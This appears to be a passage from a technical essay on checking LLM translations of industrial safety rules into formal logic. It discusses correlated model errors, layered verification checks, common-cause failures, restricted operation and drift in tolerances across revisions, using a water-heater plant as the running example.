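*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if their errors were independent, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model the same question in three ways doesn't replace using three models. Failures also coincided more on edge cases,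 such as inputs at the limit of the permitted range, where safety rules tend to matter.

Results are similar for questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. It's therefore unclear whether better translators will make joined translations more or less useful.

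*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement: models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A joined rule forbids any state that at least one translator forbids, so it can block a dangerous state that a majority vote would allow.

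The most encouraging result comes from ordinary translation. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. Of the 150 passages with a major error, 132 had the error in only one model's translation, and none had it in all four. But the judges looked only at translations that stood out as unusual, so they could easily have missed an error that all the models made in the same way.

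The calculation needs the share of loosenings that have a common cause, which none of these studies measured. If it were as low as 12%, the proportion of the Pali passages with a major error in more than one version, three translators would all loosen a clause with probability 0.013. If it were 60%, the probability would be 0.06, and both results are far above 0.001.

An operator can't realistically prove by testing that translators fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that three translators all loosen the same clause less than once in 1,000 clauses, the operator would have to test about 3,000 clauses with known answers and find no joint failures. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no practical experiment can justify assuming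 that separately written programs fail independently.

It makes more sense to look for shared causes and remove them. The translators should come from different developers, and at least one should work in a different way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives a logical formula from a sentence's grammar by fixed rules, without a language model, then uses a solver to compare that formula with a language model's translation. If a clause is already a formula, a program can produce the formula for comparison by substituting the reviewer's mapping into the old rule. Models from different developers can also correct each other. In a study by Amrollahi and colleagues, Claude diagnosed GPT's failed translations, and more of them passed after repair.

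Adding translators doesn't supply information that the source lacks, such as the purpose of the 80 °C limit. Giving each translator the original hazard analysis would probably help more than adding a fourth translator.

### The price is strictness

A joined rule forbids everything that any translator forbids by mistake. The table assumes each translator wrongly loosens 10% of clauses and wrongly tightens another 10%. The last column also assumes the tightening errors are independent.

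| Translators | All loosen a clause, independent errors | All loosen it, 30% with a shared cause | At least one tightens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 41% |

When translators' errors share causes, adding a second translator provides most of the benefit, but each further one still makes the combined check stricter. Two or three well-chosen translators therefore seem better than ten.

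Amazon has measured this trade-off in a commercial service that checks a chatbot's claims against a company's written policy. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues use three language models to translate each claim into logic, and the service approves a claim only if a solver finds that the translations agree. Compared with using a single translation, this cut wrong approvals on a test set from 27 to 10, but it also cut the share of valid claims approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. If the models' errors had been independent, fewer than 10 wrong approvals would have remained. The errors may overlap because all three models write their translations in the vocabulary of the same formal model of the policy, which may itself contain mistakes.

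Requiring judges to agree has a similar effect. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) accepted a formal statement only if two language models both found it faithful. Together, the models accepted fewer than 6% of the wrong statements, which differed from the right ones by only a few characters, but they also rejected about 40% of the right ones.

As translators improve, false alarms also make up a larger share of a strict check's rejections. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) calculates this for a judge that rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. When 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors, but when 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may check rejections less carefully.

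Even so, if some error is unavoidable, a rule that is too strict is better than one that is too loose, because people notice when a rule is too strict. When a rule shuts the heater down unnecessarily, the water goes cold, somebody complains, and an engineer can trace the shutdown to a clause. A loose rule prompts no such complaint. The verifier certifies the controller, the bottom of the tank reaches 90 °C, and every report shows the plant within its specification until the lining fails.

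Some excess strictness also goes unnoticed at first. A rule that forbids heating whenever a badge is in the room might cause no trouble until the first hard frost, when someone has left a badge on the desk and the pipes need protecting. The reviewer can find many of these cases early by running the joined rule on a year of old logs. Logs are a poor way to find loosening, but they work well for finding excess strictness because the old rule probably allowed every logged state that the joined rule forbids.

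When the translations disagree, the joined rule can apply while people resolve the disagreement. Amazon's service, much like ARTEMIS, shows the user a situation where two translations differ. At the plant, an engineer's verdict on such a situation might make the stricter translation unnecessary.

### A stack of checks in use

The project that Mei and Douglas describe is the closest existing example of combined checks on AI translation. They are putting a standard reference work, the US government's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, into Lean. A statement has to pass several checks:

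- One language model compares the Lean statement with the source, and others carry out a blind round trip through English.
- A program evaluates both sides of the formula at sample points, where the statement has numbers to evaluate.
- Once there is a proof, a program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol. If the proof still works, the statement is probably vacuous.

Any failure blocks automatic acceptance. The team compared this stack with a single judge, GPT-5.5, on three sets of labelled statements.

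| Statements | Faulty among those accepted: judge | Faulty among those accepted: stack | Correct ones flagged: judge | Correct ones flagged: stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The first row may overstate the stack's performance, because the statements come from the team's own library and some of the faults imitate errors the team had already seen there. The last two columns understate its performance, because some of the labels were wrong. Experts who reviewed the flagged graduate statements found real defects in 61 that the dataset had labelled correct, and 35 false alarms.

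Two cases show why the team wanted different kinds of checks. In the first, the source passage lists infinitely many zeros of a function in order of absolute value. The Lean version ordered them by their real parts, which is impossible for these zeros, so its assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. Every language-model judge accepted it, and only the vacuity check caught the error. In the second, the Lean version was a faithful translation of a false theorem. Only the numerical check revealed the problem, by finding a function for which the theorem fails. The safety equivalent would be a faithful translation of an old rule that was already wrong.

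But the checks overlapped a good deal on ordinary translation errors. On the undergraduate set, the language-model checks alone flagged 183 of the 186 faulty statements that the whole stack flagged. The numerical check flagged 85 faulty statements, so at least 82 of those were duplicates. (The vacuity check could do little here, since most of it needs a finished proof.)

A statement that covers too few cases can also pass the numerical check, because the program samples points only from the cases that the statement covers. Mei and Douglas call this a common failure. It is a problem for safety because it can hide loosenings like the badge rule. "Heater off while a badge is present" passes every test in which a badge is present. It also passes a vacuity check, because it constrains the heater. Only the language-model judges might then catch the error.

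### When the layers fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the usual argument for layered protection. If five safeguards each fail with probability 0.01, and their failures are independent, all five fail with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The argument depends on that independence, so a reviewer of translation checks can look for common causes of failure by listing what each check assumes.

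| Check | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| No-loosening proof | The mapping from new states to old readings |
| Shared scenarios | The agreed verdicts, and the program that encodes each situation |
| Round trip | The definitions of the new variables, and the wording of the original |
| Human approval | The choice of cases, and what people know about the rule's purpose |

One file can supply most of these assumptions, so a single mistake in it can let a wrong translation pass all four checks. Suppose the translator wrongly maps the old T to T_top, and the plant's engineers reuse that file throughout. The proof for "T_top ≤ 80" succeeds. The encoder places each stored temperature in T_top, so the scenarios agree. The back-translator turns "T_top" into "the water temperature", and the engineer who gives final approval sees a case with only one temperature in it and approves it.

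The remedy is to use a different source for each check. The old thermometer's readings can test the mapping, raw sensor data can supply the scenarios, and the requirement as it stood before the revision can be used for the round trip. The approvers can see both temperatures and the hazard analysis. In Mei and Douglas's experiments, GPT-5.5 both inspected the statements and judged the back-translations, so a misconception in that model could have affected both verdicts. A plant can avoid this by using a different judge for each.

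The four checks still share some assumptions. They all use the revised model's list of variables, so none of them will detect a hazard that the model leaves out.

### An order for the checks

People have work to do before any of the checks run. They have to approve the relation between new states and old readings, and give verdicts on the scenarios. After that, this order wastes the least:

1. The no-loosening proof, together with the vacuity checks.
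2. The round trip, with every definition expanded.
3. The hidden scenarios.
4. Human judgement of single cases.

The proof comes first because repeated attempts don't weaken it. As long as the relation stays fixed, a loosening that the proof rules out on the first attempt is still ruled out on the hundredth. The round trip comes second because, although repeated attempts do weaken it, each run uses only computing time. Every failure on a hidden scenario gives the translator some information about the library, so only translations that have passed the earlier checks should be tested on hidden scenarios. Human review comes fourth because human attention is the scarcest resource, and by then people can concentrate on the clauses that the other checks left open.

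Applied to the plant's three rules, the first check to stop each loosening depends on who supplied the relation between the models:

| Loosened rule | Cautious relation from the reviewer | Mapping from the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ≤ 80 | Proof | Scenario with the top at 90, bottom at 60 |
| T_top ≤ 80 | Proof | Scenario with the top at 60, bottom at 90 |
| One 60-second deadline for both alarms | Proof | Round trip |
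| Heater off while a badge is present | Proof | Round trip |

The middle column depends on the reviewer having thought of everything the relation should allow, including a visitor without a badge. The right-hand column needs a scenario library that includes unmixed states. Without those states, both temperature rules reach the people at the end, who will probably reject the rules only if someone shows them a tank with two different temperatures.

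### Accept, refuse or restrict

A reviewer can accept a translation when it has passed all four checks, a named person has decided every clause that the source left open, and the record of attempts shows nothing unusual. For example, eight unexplained failures before a pass are enough to justify waiting.

A reviewer who refuses can send back either the translation or the model. The translator can correct the mean rule, but only the modeller can repair the merged alarm. The reviewer should also refuse when a check fails and nobody can say why, even if the deadline is close. Until a new version arrives, the plant stays on its backup controller and the old rule.

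Between these lies a third option, letting the new controller run only where the old and new rules nearly agree. If the tank is almost perfectly mixed, it hardly matters whether the limit applies to the mean or the maximum. The higher of the two temperatures equals the mean plus half the difference between them, so if T_top and T_bot stay within 2 °C of each other, "mean ≤ 80" guarantees

max(T_top, T_bot) ≤ 80 + 2/2 = 81

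Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide whether 81 °C is tolerable. If it isn't, lowering the limit on the mean to 79 °C keeps both temperatures at or below 80 °C, and the restricted rule then passes the no-loosening proof under the cautious relation.

The exact form of the restriction matters. It should read

|T_top − T_bot| ≤ 2 and mean ≤ 80

and not "if |T_top − T_bot| ≤ 2, then mean ≤ 80". The second version says nothing about a tank whose temperatures differ by more than 2 °C, so it accepts such a tank at any temperature, and a controller could satisfy it by letting the water separate into layers.

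The plant also needs a monitor that reads both thermometers directly and switches to the backup controller when the difference between their readings grows. A proof that the controller keeps the water mixed isn't enough, because the revised model's dynamics may be wrong. The monitor should act before the difference reaches 2 °C, since a hot heating element keeps warming the water for a while after it switches off. Knight and Leveson describe a comparable arrangement that Airbus used for the A310's wing flaps. Two programs ran side by side, and if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures.

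The plant can also add restrictions for the other two rules. It can apply the 10-second deadline to every alarm until the model distinguishes gas from smoke again, and it can keep the room locked to anyone without a badge. Both restrictions are inconvenient and should have an end date, because otherwise they may become permanent or an operator may quietly relax them. Restricted operation also produces no evidence about the states it excludes. If the two temperatures never differ by more than 2 °C for a year, operators learn nothing from that year about what happens when they are 90 °C and 60 °C.

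### Twenty small revisions

A reviewer who insists on exact equivalence will reject many harmless translations, so some tolerance seems reasonable. A new sensor may round differently, for instance, and moving the limit by up to 0.5 °C could be well within the safety margin. But if the reviewer compares each version only with the one before, the tolerances add up, just as small errors in the mappings do:

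80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90

After 20 revisions the limit can be 90 °C, although no single step exceeded the tolerance.

Unbiased rounding would hardly ever raise the limit by 5 °C or more over 20 revisions. If each revision moved the limit by a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 °C, the limit after 20 revisions would typically be within about 1.3 °C of the original. A rise of 5 °C or more therefore suggests a consistent upward bias, perhaps from a translator's training or from an operator who resubmits until the answer is convenient.

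The reviewer should instead compare every version with the last one that people approved in full, and apply the tolerance to the total change. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C, the limit can't rise above 80.5 °C before people look at the whole specification again. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it shows which revision introduced a change.

This requires the plant to keep the approved specification, its world model, and the relations linking that model to every later one. If those relations are cautious, each one adds some uncertainty about what the old thermometer would have read. If each adds 0.5 °C, then after 20 revisions the old reading could be up to 10 °C above the new one, and the new limit would have to be 70 °C to be sure of respecting the old limit of 80 °C. The errors still accumulate, but now they make the rule stricter, so the operators will ask for a full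 review long before the twentieth revision.

A full approval resets the comparison, so it must not become routine. If people approve 80.5 °C one year, 81 the next and 81.5 the year after, the limit still creeps up, even though they approved each step. Whoever approves a new baseline should see the original limit, every baseline since, and the reason for each change. At 81.5 °C, the engineer needs to know whether the lining can take 1.5 °C more than its first specification allowed, which a materials test can answer.
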